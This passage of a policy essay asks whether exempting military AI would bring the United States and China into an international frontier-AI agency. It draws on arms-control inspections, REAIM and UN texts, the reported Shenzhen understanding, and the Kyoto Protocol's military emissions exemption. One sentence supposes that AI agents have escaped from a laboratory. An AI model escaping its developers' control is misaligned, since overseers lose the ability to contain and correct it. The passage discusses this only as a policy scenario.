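Governments also fear that a rival would sign the rules and then cheat. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to The Conversation. Each government gains by breaking the rules if the other keeps them, and loses by keeping them if the other breaks them. Each therefore has a reason to cheat, even though both would be safer under mutual restraint. Distrust between Washington and Beijing makes this worse. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in an American journal of security policy, describe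 the Chinese Communist Party as investing in military technology for goals fundamentally at odds with those of the United States, including an invasion of Taiwan. An official who shares that view will not expect China to honour a secret limit on training. Inspection is the usual remedy for fear of cheating, but secrecy prevents it, so the two fears reinforce each other.

Governments have rarely accepted limits on weapons they value highly unless those weapons also horrified them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a state's desire for a limit depends on how it weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate effects and the danger to political order. Software that sorts intelligence reports is useful and causes far less revulsion than poison gas. This helps explain why the United States and China declined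 to endorse even a non-binding text on military AI at the REAIM summit in February 2026.

Yet states have let inspectors into military sites before. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Russian inspectors did the same under START from 1995, and the Chemical Weapons Convention sends international inspectors to military stockpiles. Governments accepted these visits partly out of fear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about the IAEA, whose inspections states accepted despite the cost and the intrusion on their sovereignty because they believed strongly that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. It assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would have a similar conviction, since many leading figures in AI from both countries have signed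 a statement on the danger. But those signatories do not run defence ministries, and the assumption covers only governments that have already decided to negotiate.

The inspections were also reciprocal and narrow. The Soviet Union had two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, and the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, which revealed little beyond the type of missile, and their equipment was designed to disrupt the base as little as possible. Fujimoto and Benz, who recount the episode, argue that AI has no equivalent test. No instrument can detect that a model will cause harm before it does so, and research on models' internal workings has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

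Fujimoto and Benz's argument is strong for safety evaluations but weaker for limits on computation. Belfield observes that although a finished model may be intangible, training it requires costly equipment and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can monitor, much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium. He would start with remote cryptographic checks and admit auditors to data centres later. An inspector who checked only whether a military cluster had trained anything above a threshold would learn how large the cluster was and how hard it was working. Generals would dislike that too, but, like a neutron count, it would reveal less than a model's test results.

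Sites where armed forces use AI to make new weapons are harder to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production plants as highly feasible within two to four years, but warns that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy are probably large barriers. Inspectors might also not know what to look for, since nobody can predict which weapons AI will help invent.

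American conduct during the Council of Europe negotiations makes the second premise even less certain. According to Hoxtell's interviews, US officials argued that the treaty should cover national security, partly because countries with poor human-rights records, such as China, could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include national security, and the Americans eventually gave way. The Biden administration was thus ready to put some security work under a treaty, at least one without inspectors, and expected the same rule to keep China out. The episode weakens the premise for the United States but supports it for China.

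### Whether an exemption would bring them in

Both governments already belong to, and benefit from, international bodies that leave their armed forces alone, including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IAEA, which has 178 members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from earlier security agreements, finds that such agreements often offer states clear benefits for joining and staying. An AI agency could offer access to foreign markets and protection against other countries' mistakes. Trager and colleagues note that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged nuclear power around the world, and think one major AI failure could frighten investors and the public in the same way. China showed some interest in new institutions in July 2025, when it proposed an international AI cooperation organisation, according to Tech Policy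 Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, though a cooperation body need not involve foreign officials examining DeepSeek's training runs.

The American record is much less encouraging. The UN's Global Dialogue exempts military AI, but the United States still did not support it. Washington objected to centralised control and lost innovation, which a military exemption does not address.

The Council of Europe's negotiators met the same obstacle. Hoxtell reports that US officials said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules for public bodies but not for private firms. They insisted on an opt-in, under which each state chooses whether and how to apply the treaty to its companies, and argued that Washington could not sign otherwise. The Commission wanted companies covered by default, but the US position prevailed, and the United States signed in September 2024. So the United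 States did require an exemption as a condition of signing, and it was for companies. An agency for frontier AI cannot grant that exemption, because companies build most frontier models and are nearly all that is left to govern once the armed forces are excluded.

The idea of an agency has had little support elsewhere. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency.

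Defenders of the argument can reply that all this happened before the summer of 2026. Twenty countries have since asked UN members to explore an institution, and the United States and China have agreed to talk. A government that has watched AI agents escape from a laboratory may accept rules for its firms that it refused a year earlier, and a military exemption could then persuade it to join. That is possible, but in this scenario the government would join mainly out of fear, and the exemption would only remove a remaining obstacle. Even with the exemption, it might not join. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change left out some military emissions, and the United States never ratified it. Of the four premises, the third has the least evidence.

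### What would remain

If companies build most frontier models, an agency with authority only over companies would still cover most frontier models, including those behind the attack on Hugging Face. The agency's powers could also grow. Belfield recalls that the IAEA's first inspection guidelines, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. Its inspections are now extensive and intrusive. He expects an AI agency to develop similarly, from tests by national institutes to shared standards and eventually trial inspections of data centres.

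But as the IAEA grew, its inspectors gained deeper access to civil programmes without gaining authority over the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaties that did limit those arsenals were separate agreements. An AI agency that began with a military exemption might likewise become very good at inspecting companies while military AI stayed exempt.

The exemption might expand to commercial models, because the reasons for refusing inspection also apply to them. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, as Csernatoni recounts, and American forces have used Claude in a war. An agency that tested Claude would learn the weaknesses of a tool those forces have relied on. A government that took its own case for secrecy seriously would want the exemption to cover such models too, or at least the versions its services run. Global Partners Digital (2025),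 a digital rights group, had a related worry that the UN's non-military limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

Negotiators could prevent this with the builder line, which would keep commercial models under the rules no matter who bought them and leave the agency with most of its work. But the armed forces would then get much less secrecy than they will insist on if the second premise is true. Narrowing the exemption makes the fourth premise more plausible, but makes it less plausible that the exemption would satisfy the two governments.

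The number of exempt models may also understate how much danger the agency would miss. Trager and colleagues warn that competition between armed forces can be much more severe than competition between firms, and can lead states to take serious risks. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists believed there was a small chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. A handful of exempt models could therefore account for a large share of the danger. Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on that share, and one can calculate the break-even point. The share will change. As long as armed forces buy their models from companies, a narrow exemption takes little away from the agency's oversight, but governments also have less reason to want it because they have few programmes of their own to protect. If they start to train frontier models themselves, they will want the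 exemption more, and it will remove more of what the agency was meant to watch.

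## What the United States and China have accepted and refused

The United States and China have had many chances since 2023 to accept or refuse commitments on civilian and military AI. Each has accepted some military commitments and refused others, and the United States has rejected civilian arrangements that already excluded armed forces. If their participation depended on a military exemption, we would instead expect them to accept civilian commitments fairly readily and refuse military ones.

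The table lists the main cases. "Accepted" covers everything from signing a founding treaty to agreeing in a conversation that only one side has described, so the entries do not count equally. None of them gives outsiders the right to inspect anything.

| Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Military** | | |
| Call to action, REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Accepted | Accepted |
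| American political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Accepted, as its author | Did not join |
| Blueprint for action, REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Accepted | Refused |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, Lima, November 2024 | Accepted | Accepted |
| UN resolution scheduling talks on military AI, December 2025 | Voted against | Not among the five votes against |
| Pathways to Action, REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Refused | Refused |
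| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Accepted | Accepted, by the American account |
| **Civilian** | | |
| UN resolution on AI and sustainable development, March 2024 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Declaration of the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Refused | Accepted |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2025 | Refused | Accepted |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Accepted | Accepted |
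| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Not a signatory | Accepted, as its founder |

### Military commitments that they accepted

The United States and China both endorsed the call to action that closed the first REAIM summit on military AI in February 2023. The Netherlands hosted the summit in The Hague with South Korea, and some 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* gives more than 60. Both counts include China.

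China promised little by endorsing the call that REAIM (2023) published. The endorsers recognised that states use military AI in different ways and invited companies, academics and campaigners to keep discussing its benefits and risks. Critics told Reuters that the call was not legally binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones. China accepted military AI as a suitable subject for an international statement, but it accepted no rule that would change what a Chinese laboratory does.

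At the same summit, the United States put forward its own framework, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. States that join agree to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to test it rigorously throughout its working life, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States wrote that last commitment, a safeguard against loss of control, with its own armed forces in mind. However, each state decides for itself whether it has complied. According to the South China Morning Post, 45 countries had joined by November 2023, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

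The clearest commitment both countries have made is also the narrowest. When President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and each government included this in its published account of the meeting. Neither gave up anything it was known to want, since no nuclear power has announced plans to let software decide on a launch, and neither could check whether the other complied.

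### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the evidence is a television interview the next day. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

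In one interview, he described the commitment in three ways that differ in scope. The first, covering "any military decisions", would include a drone's choice of target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which leaves out the drone unless its strike is a major action. Later he said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered an offensive and left every later choice to machines would satisfy that version. It might not apply to Jiang's example of an automatic defensive response that the other country mistakes for an attack.

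The Chinese account of the meeting, published on the government's website the same day, does not mention military decisions. According to that account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's own appeal, but used the words "the two sides agreed" for an action plan covering the relationship as a whole. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, repeated Xinhua's wording on AI in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

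None of this contradicts Bessent, because Chinese summaries of summits are selective. Xi may have made a general remark about human control that the American side took for a military commitment, or the presidents may have agreed on the military point and Beijing chosen not to publish it. Either way, China has not publicly committed itself to what Bessent described.

Later reports add little. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), in the *Epoch Times*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd asked the White House for more detail and received no reply before publication. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen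 even as trade, tech disputes linger* in *The Straits Times*.

### Military commitments that they refused

China endorsed the 2023 REAIM text but rejected the next one. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action", and China was among those that did not, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Press coverage concentrated on the nuclear clause, as in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024). But Xi accepted a nuclear commitment in Lima two months later, so Beijing cannot have objected to the subject itself.

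The states that endorsed the blueprint wanted humans to control every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. That would cover much of early warning and intelligence analysis, where armed forces have good reason to want AI. In Lima, Xi accepted human control over the decision alone, and he made that commitment to one other nuclear power rather than in a document that sixty governments had drafted together. Beijing had told the summit in The Hague that it preferred to work through the United Nations, so its objection in 2024 may have been to the breadth of the clause, to the forum, or to both.

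The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 summit texts but refused the third, the "Pathways to Action" agreed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the time, and neither the United States nor China was among them. RSIS (2026), the school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsers by late February, well below the more than 60 that endorsed the 2024 Seoul text. By July, the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 and included Britain, France and Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons and large military programmes.

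The United States changed its position between Seoul and A Coruña after a new administration took office that was turning away from multilateral texts in general. The American armed forces had not acquired new secrets in that time that would explain the change. Two months before A Coruña, the United States had also voted against the UN resolution that scheduled informal talks on military AI. Several delegates in A Coruña said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). That helps explain the low number of signatures but not the American refusal.

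These refusals support the premise that both governments would stay out of an agency with authority over their military programmes. A government that will not endorse voluntary principles for its armed forces is unlikely to open its military laboratories to inspectors. This evidence is weaker for the United States than it looks, because the same administration was also refusing civilian texts for reasons unrelated to its armed forces.

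### Civilian commitments that they accepted

The United States and China have accepted civilian AI texts mainly when the texts required little of them. In March 2024 the United States and more than fifty other states sponsored a draft UN General Assembly resolution on using non-military AI for sustainable development (United Nations, 2024). The Assembly adopted it that month without a vote. Both governments were also among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which closed a summit in India in February 2026. Its seven pillars include economic growth, AI for science, worker training, and secure and trusted AI (ThePrint, 2026).

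The best evidence for the exemption argument comes from February 2026, when the United States and China, within two weeks, refused to endorse a declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and endorsed a civilian one in New Delhi. But the A Coruña declaration was about restraint in the use of AI, while the New Delhi one was largely about spreading AI and its benefits. A government that dislikes restraint would have made the same two choices even if neither text had covered military AI, so the comparison cannot show whether the two governments objected to the military subject or to the restraint.

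China has also founded a civilian organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

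The organisation's founding agreement excludes military matters. Article 2, which sets out the organisation's purposes, contains no such limit, but Article 3 expressly confines its work to civilian AI, as Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, notes in the fullest published commentary on the point (Magliveras 2026). The functions in Article 3 are mostly about cooperation. Members will match suppliers of AI with customers, build up one another's expertise, share best practice, encourage open-source development and try to align their technical standards and governance rules. Article 3 does not list inspection or certification.

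The voting rules also show how little Beijing had at stake. Members decide by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of those present and voting. Magliveras describes no veto, so other members could outvote China in an organisation it proposed and hosts. A government can accept being outvoted when the majority has no power to send anyone into its laboratories.

The exclusion is better evidence about China than about the United States, because Beijing could propose whatever remit it liked. It was willing to include the military in a list of principles, but not in the remit of an organisation. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on all countries, and major powers above all, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using AI for military purposes. That sentence covers research as well as use, which few of the later texts do. Beijing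 may merely have copied the limit that the UN had already put on its own dialogue, but of all the Chinese decisions since 2023, the exclusion still fits the exemption argument best.

The Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai is open to every state and leaves military AI outside its remit, yet the United States has not signed. This is poor evidence of whether a military exemption would attract the United States to a neutral agency, because an American government would hardly join a Chinese-led body whatever its remit.

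### Civilian commitments that they refused

Nearly all the refusals have come from the United States. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. That September it rejected the UN's Global Dialogue, which excludes military AI and has no authority over anyone. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser on science and technology, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control of AI. When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026, Brookings (2026) described a widening divide between the two powers, with China building its own alternative structure.

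It is harder to find a civilian text that China has refused. Neither China nor the United States was among the first signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026. China's record is better partly because nobody has yet asked Beijing to let foreign officials examine DeepSeek's training runs or to make its market access depend on an outside judgement of its regulators. Its willingness to sign civilian declarations is therefore weak evidence of whether it would join an agency such as the IAIO, which would judge every member's regulators.

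### Agreements without inspectors

These choices count most heavily against the claim that a military exemption would be enough to bring in the United States. It rejected a discussion forum that did not cover its armed forces, and an agency that certified regulators or inspected companies would demand far more.

The best reply is that the United States objected to the United Nations and not to rules as such. The September 2026 agreement gives this some support, because a year after Kratsios's speech the same administration accepted a channel for reporting AI incidents and a standing dialogue with China. The American announcement called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, Bessent announced its launch on 11 November. The arrangement does not fit neatly into either half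 of the table, since an AI incident can begin in a company and end on a military network. If Washington will deal with Beijing but not with a UN body, the most likely agency is something like the small council that Scher and colleagues propose, and the two governments would then settle the military question between themselves.

It is harder to say whether an exemption is necessary. Trump, Biden and Xi have all made or reportedly made commitments about military AI, so the subject is not taboo. But these commitments concern how officers use AI, and each government remains the sole judge of its own conduct. A state can promise to keep humans in charge of its weapons and still refuse all inspections, and nothing in the record shows how either government would respond to a request for one.

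Governments now rarely accept verified limits on any weapon, not only on AI. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, one of only two from the 2010s, has no successor. Governments' silence on inspection in AI negotiations since 2023 therefore may not reflect a judgement about military AI in particular. Anyone who hopes for full coverage also needs a reason to think that AI will reverse a thirty-year trend.

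### Rival readings of the two governments' motives

A military exemption is worth offering only if it meets a government's actual objection, and analysts disagree about what the objections are. On one reading, the United States is mainly concerned with commercial and technological competition. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that is hawkish on China, describes Washington as publicly committed to winning a race and as having removed the previous administration's regulations to move faster. Bessent argued similarly after Shenzhen, saying that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against the Chinese models behind AI-based cyberattacks. On this reading, Washington will resist anything that slows its companies down, and a military exemption would not meet that objection.

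On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a presidential memorandum on AI in national security. Analysts at Fudan University (2026) conclude that the White House wants to leave commercial suppliers less freedom to interrupt, degrade or change their models during national-security missions. A government that will not let its own supplier switch off a model during a mission is unlikely to give that power to an international agency. The same analysis cites Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Pentagon official, who sees considerable continuity with the Biden years in how the memorandum keeps responsibility for AI within military and intelligence chains of command. If he is right, the Shenzhen understanding probably required no change in US policy, which already kept a responsible human in the chain. The understanding also leaves room for a large expansion of autonomous weapons.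 Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, seven weeks before Trump reportedly agreed that humans would stay involved.

The two readings could both be true, which weakens the argument for a military exemption. If the United States is protecting both its companies and its armed forces, an exemption may be necessary for it to take part but far from enough.

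Analysts disagree more sharply about China's motives. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will hold American firms to the rules while the Communist Party ensures that nobody enforces them in China. Second, it knows that it is behind, particularly in foundation models, so limits would hold back the leader more than itself. If cheating were the only motive, one would expect China to endorse every text without inspections that it was offered, but it turned down three on military AI between 2023 and 2026. The institute could fairly answer that its argument concerns treaties, which American courts can enforce, and that these texts were declarations, which bind nobody. But then nothing Beijing has signed or refused on military AI so far can confirm that it intends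 to cheat.

The claim that China is behind is disputed. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), calls the shortage of computing power a managed condition and no longer a crisis, because Chinese laboratories have reorganised their work around it. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) was already calling for rules on military AI and warning against an arms race when few outside the field saw a race in frontier models that China could be losing. This suggests that Beijing has reasons for wanting limits besides being behind, and that its interest may not fade as it catches up.

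Chinese analysts describe a government interested above all in stable relations. Wu Xinbo, dean of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan, told Global Times after Shenzhen that the presidents had already reached a consensus on a range of issues in Beijing and Washington earlier in the year, and that officials should now carry it out. On that view, an understanding about AI is one part of a wider settlement. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told *The Straits Times* that the two sides may prefer relatively easy subjects, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. He counted AI and chip controls among the contentious ones. A statement about human involvement, with no text and no inspectors, is about as easy as an agreement on AI can be.

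He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, raised a more concrete grievance. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese firms had been renting in overseas data centres. He wants Washington to address what he calls the negative factors it has introduced. He was talking about trade, not an agency, but his complaint suggests that Beijing might set a different condition for joining one. Belfield's proposal would deny advanced chips to states without certified rules, which implies that certified states could buy them. For a government short of chips, that could be a stronger inducement than a promise to exempt its military, but Washington is currently tightening its chip restrictions.

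## The climate treaties: did exempting military emissions buy participation?

Governments have already tried something close to the trade that supporters of a military exemption propose. In 1997 the United States asked for special treatment of its armed forces under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Other governments granted part of the request, and the United States stayed out anyway. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the argument that an exemption would secure great-power participation, because military emissions were never the main American objection to the treaty.

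### What Kyoto left out

Delegates adopted the Protocol on 11 December 1997. Industrialised countries had to bring their combined emissions at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, and the American target was a 7 per cent cut. Each country's limit applied to its national total, so the rules for calculating that total determined which emissions the treaty restrained.

The rules that matter for armed forces are in decision 2/CP.3, which the conference of the UN climate convention passed on the same day as the Kyoto Protocol (UNFCCC, 1998). Paragraph 4 exempts bunker fuel, the fuel sold to ships and aircraft on international journeys, from the Protocol's emissions limits. It restates an older accounting rule and applies to civilian as well as military transport. Paragraph 5, which was new, exempts emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United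 Nations" and assigns other emissions from operations to one or more of the countries involved. States must still report both kinds of exempt emissions separately.

An internal US government brief, *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), explains how the rules applied to the Pentagon:

| Military emissions | Do they count towards the national limit? |
|---|---|
| Buildings and ordinary vehicles at home | Yes, as for a private company |
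| Operations and training at home | Yes |
| Fuel sold for international flights and voyages | No |
| Multilateral operations under the UN Charter | No |
| Other activity abroad | Yes, in the host country's total unless the governments agree otherwise |

Many later accounts describe a much larger exemption. Common Dreams (2015), an American news site, published the claim that US negotiators had freed the military from "any required reductions" in emissions. Global Policy Forum similarly reported that the United States won a complete exemption for its military operations worldwide, and that the Bush administration then refused to sign. The United States in fact signed under Bill Clinton, on 12 November 1998 (Congressional Research Service, *Global Climate Change*), but never ratified the treaty.

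Burkely Hermann studied declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, and reached a different conclusion. In a passage quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022), Hermann writes that the exemptions were narrower than the Pentagon or critics of the agreement would have liked. When the treaty was new, its opponents also considered the exemptions narrow. NCPA, an American think tank, complained that day-to-day operations, training and war games were not exempt.

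The phrase "pursuant to the Charter" left governments a good deal of room for interpretation. The State Department's *The Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (1998) counted the 1983 invasion of Grenada among the exempt operations, although the Security Council had not authorised it and the General Assembly deplored it. An AI treaty that exempted military projects "consistent with international law" would similarly let the government that wanted the exemption judge whether its project qualified.

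### What the Pentagon asked for

*Climate Treaty* (1997), a US government memo written about a week before the conference opened, reports that the defence department had wanted far more, a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, and that no other agency or White House office supported it. The State Department strongly resisted proposing any national security exemption at Kyoto. Stuart Eizenstat, who would lead the US delegation, seemed to think that trying and failing to win one would hurt the administration more at home than not trying.

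The department then put forward a shorter list of requests. It wanted exemptions for military bunker fuel and for multilateral operations, which in its view included all training overseas. It also wanted the administration to promise that no domestic climate programme would limit operations or training. Finally, it wanted the United States to count the emissions of its overseas bases in its own total. Although this would have added to the total, it would have made the national target easier to meet, because the armed forces were shrinking and bringing troops home, so the bases' emissions were falling.

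State Department staff advised against seeking an article in the Protocol itself, because a conference decision or a statement by the chair would attract less attention and could wait until near the end of the meeting. The conference eventually adopted the exemption as a decision. American negotiators still struggled to persuade other countries, according to a National Security Archive summary reproduced by IMI (2022), a German research group critical of the military.

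Afterwards the administration claimed complete success. "We achieved everything they [the defence department] outlined as necessary to protect military operations," Eizenstat (1998) told senators in *Eizenstat Prepared Testimony on Kyoto Protocol*. The department did get roughly what it had asked for abroad on its shorter list, though governments would have to settle the accounting for bases and joint training among themselves. It did not get the blanket exemption. *Climate Change/Military*, a memo to Clinton from four of his advisers (Steinberg, Stern and colleagues, 1998), described the Pentagon as "reasonably satisfied".

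Little was at stake for the climate. According to the same memo, the defence department produced 1.4 per cent of US carbon emissions, and operations and training produced 0.8 per cent. Even the blanket exemption would have covered less than 1 per cent of US emissions.

But the exemption soon spread from the treaty to domestic policy. Steinberg and colleagues recommended that the administration publicly oppose any limits on operations and training at home. They expected this to quiet critics but warned that industries might complain about having to make the military's share of the cuts. By November 1998 the administration had decided that domestic climate measures must not impair operations or training. Emissions from a training flight over Nevada would still have counted towards the American total, so if the air force did not cut its emissions, someone else would have had to cut more.

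### Why the United States stayed out

The Senate had stated its terms before the Kyoto conference met. Its consent to a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators voting. On 25 July 1997 it passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records a vote of 95 to 0, with five senators not voting.

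The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two main conditions for signing a climate agreement. An agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions should also include specific commitments for developing countries in the same period, and it should not seriously harm the American economy. The resolution does not mention the armed forces, and a military exemption could not have met either condition.

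Kyoto did not meet the test on developing countries, as Eizenstat conceded to the Senate two months later. The administration said it would not submit the Protocol for ratification until those countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. At a May 1998 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on International Relations' *The Kyoto Protocol* (1998), the committee's chairman, Benjamin Gilman, complained that the treaty limited 38 countries and exempted 130, including China. He summed up the Chinese position as "Three Nos": no obligations, no voluntary commitments and no future negotiations to bind China. Another congressman cited a forecast that petrol would cost almost 50 cents more a gallon and that over a million jobs a year could disappear.

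George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001 for much the same reasons. *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (White House, 2001) objects that Kyoto exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon, 2001) recounts that he also mentioned the energy crisis and gaps in the science when he announced later that month that the United States would not implement the treaty. None of these reasons concerned the armed forces.

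Some opponents objected on military grounds despite the exemption. In early 1998 Dick Cheney and Jeane Kirkpatrick, who had served in earlier Republican administrations, and others signed newspaper advertisements arguing that Kyoto would hurt the armed forces. NCPA quoted a military estimate that a 10 per cent cut in fuel would reduce flying by 210,000 hours a year. It also reported an argument by Lawrence Eagleburger, a former secretary of state, and two former defence officials that under the treaty the armed forces could defend American interests only on missions that the United Nations had approved. But the Protocol limited only emissions, and the State Department read even the exemption as covering some operations that the Security Council had not authorised.

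The military objection was still secondary. Inter Press Service reported at the time that the main argument in Congress was about developing countries and that the security charge was recent. Even a critic who thought the danger to the armed forces was serious complained in the Ashbrook Center's *Global Warming vs. US National Security* that it had "generated little discussion". The objection could have mattered more in private, since Cheney was vice president when Bush rejected the treaty.

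### Whether the exemption failed as a price

The exemption satisfied the Pentagon, which had asked for it, at least for a while. But ratification was up to the Senate, and senators had asked for something else. Negotiators on an AI agency could easily make the same mistake by treating what a defence ministry says it needs as what the country needs in order to join, when the legislature is mainly worried about jobs or China.

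American negotiators themselves pointed to a concession other than the military exemption. Eizenstat told the Senate that the United States could not have made its commitment at Kyoto without the market mechanisms, which let countries buy emission reductions from one another. Washington also got the dates and list of gases it preferred, and credit for planting forests. A government can get nearly every term it negotiates for and still not ratify, because its negotiators don't decide on ratification.

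The exemption may have helped. Without it, the Pentagon might have fought the treaty openly, and Clinton might not have signed. But it was not enough to get the United States to ratify Kyoto. Ratification failed for other reasons, so we cannot tell from this case whether an exemption was necessary.

Some opponents may also have wanted no treaty at all. Hagel had objected that developing countries were exempt, but in July 1998 he introduced a measure that would largely have stopped the State Department from spending money to promote other countries' participation. The Los Angeles Times' *The Siege of Kyoto* pointed out that he was now trying to prevent the participation he had complained was missing. No concession would have won over someone opposed to any treaty, and similar opponents of an AI agency could cite military secrecy even if resolving that concern would not change their position.

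Kyoto also exempted developing countries from new commitments, as governments had agreed in 1995, before the talks began. This exemption kept China inside the climate regime, but it became the strongest American argument for staying out. A military exemption for AI could have a similar effect even if it applied equally to everyone. An American senator might see it mainly as permission for the Chinese armed forces to train whatever they liked, especially if she expected American companies to obey the rules. Each government also looks at what an exemption allows its rivals to do, so an exemption can make an agency less attractive, contrary to what supporters usually assume.

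The timing also mattered, because the other parties made the concession in December 1997, before the United States had signed or ratified the treaty. The concession was part of a decision that applied to every country, so the others could not take it back when the United States rejected the treaty. It took effect in 2005 with the exemption in place, though the United States had not joined. Negotiators on an AI agency could avoid this by making any exemption take effect only once the states that asked for it had ratified.

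### Paris and the reporting of military emissions

The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto's negotiated limits with targets that each country sets for itself. Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption* (2015) quoted a report that armed forces would no longer be automatically exempt, although countries would not have to cut military emissions. Some campaigners see no change, and the blog post *examining military exceptionalism and its overarching impact* argues that Paris reaffirmed Kyoto's position. Both readings can be right, because a country may now include its whole military in its target or leave it out.

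The accounting rules have changed less than the targets. Governments still use the 2006 guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. These put military fuel in a category for fuel use that fits nowhere else, and they exclude bunker fuel and multilateral operations from national totals. A state may also merge its military figures with another category or mark them confidential. The entry for an army's emissions may therefore be blank or include emissions from unrelated machinery.

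Merging military emissions into a larger figure does less harm than leaving them out. If a government counts all the fuel sold in the country, the national total includes the army's share. But when outsiders cannot separate that share, the public cannot hold the army responsible for it.

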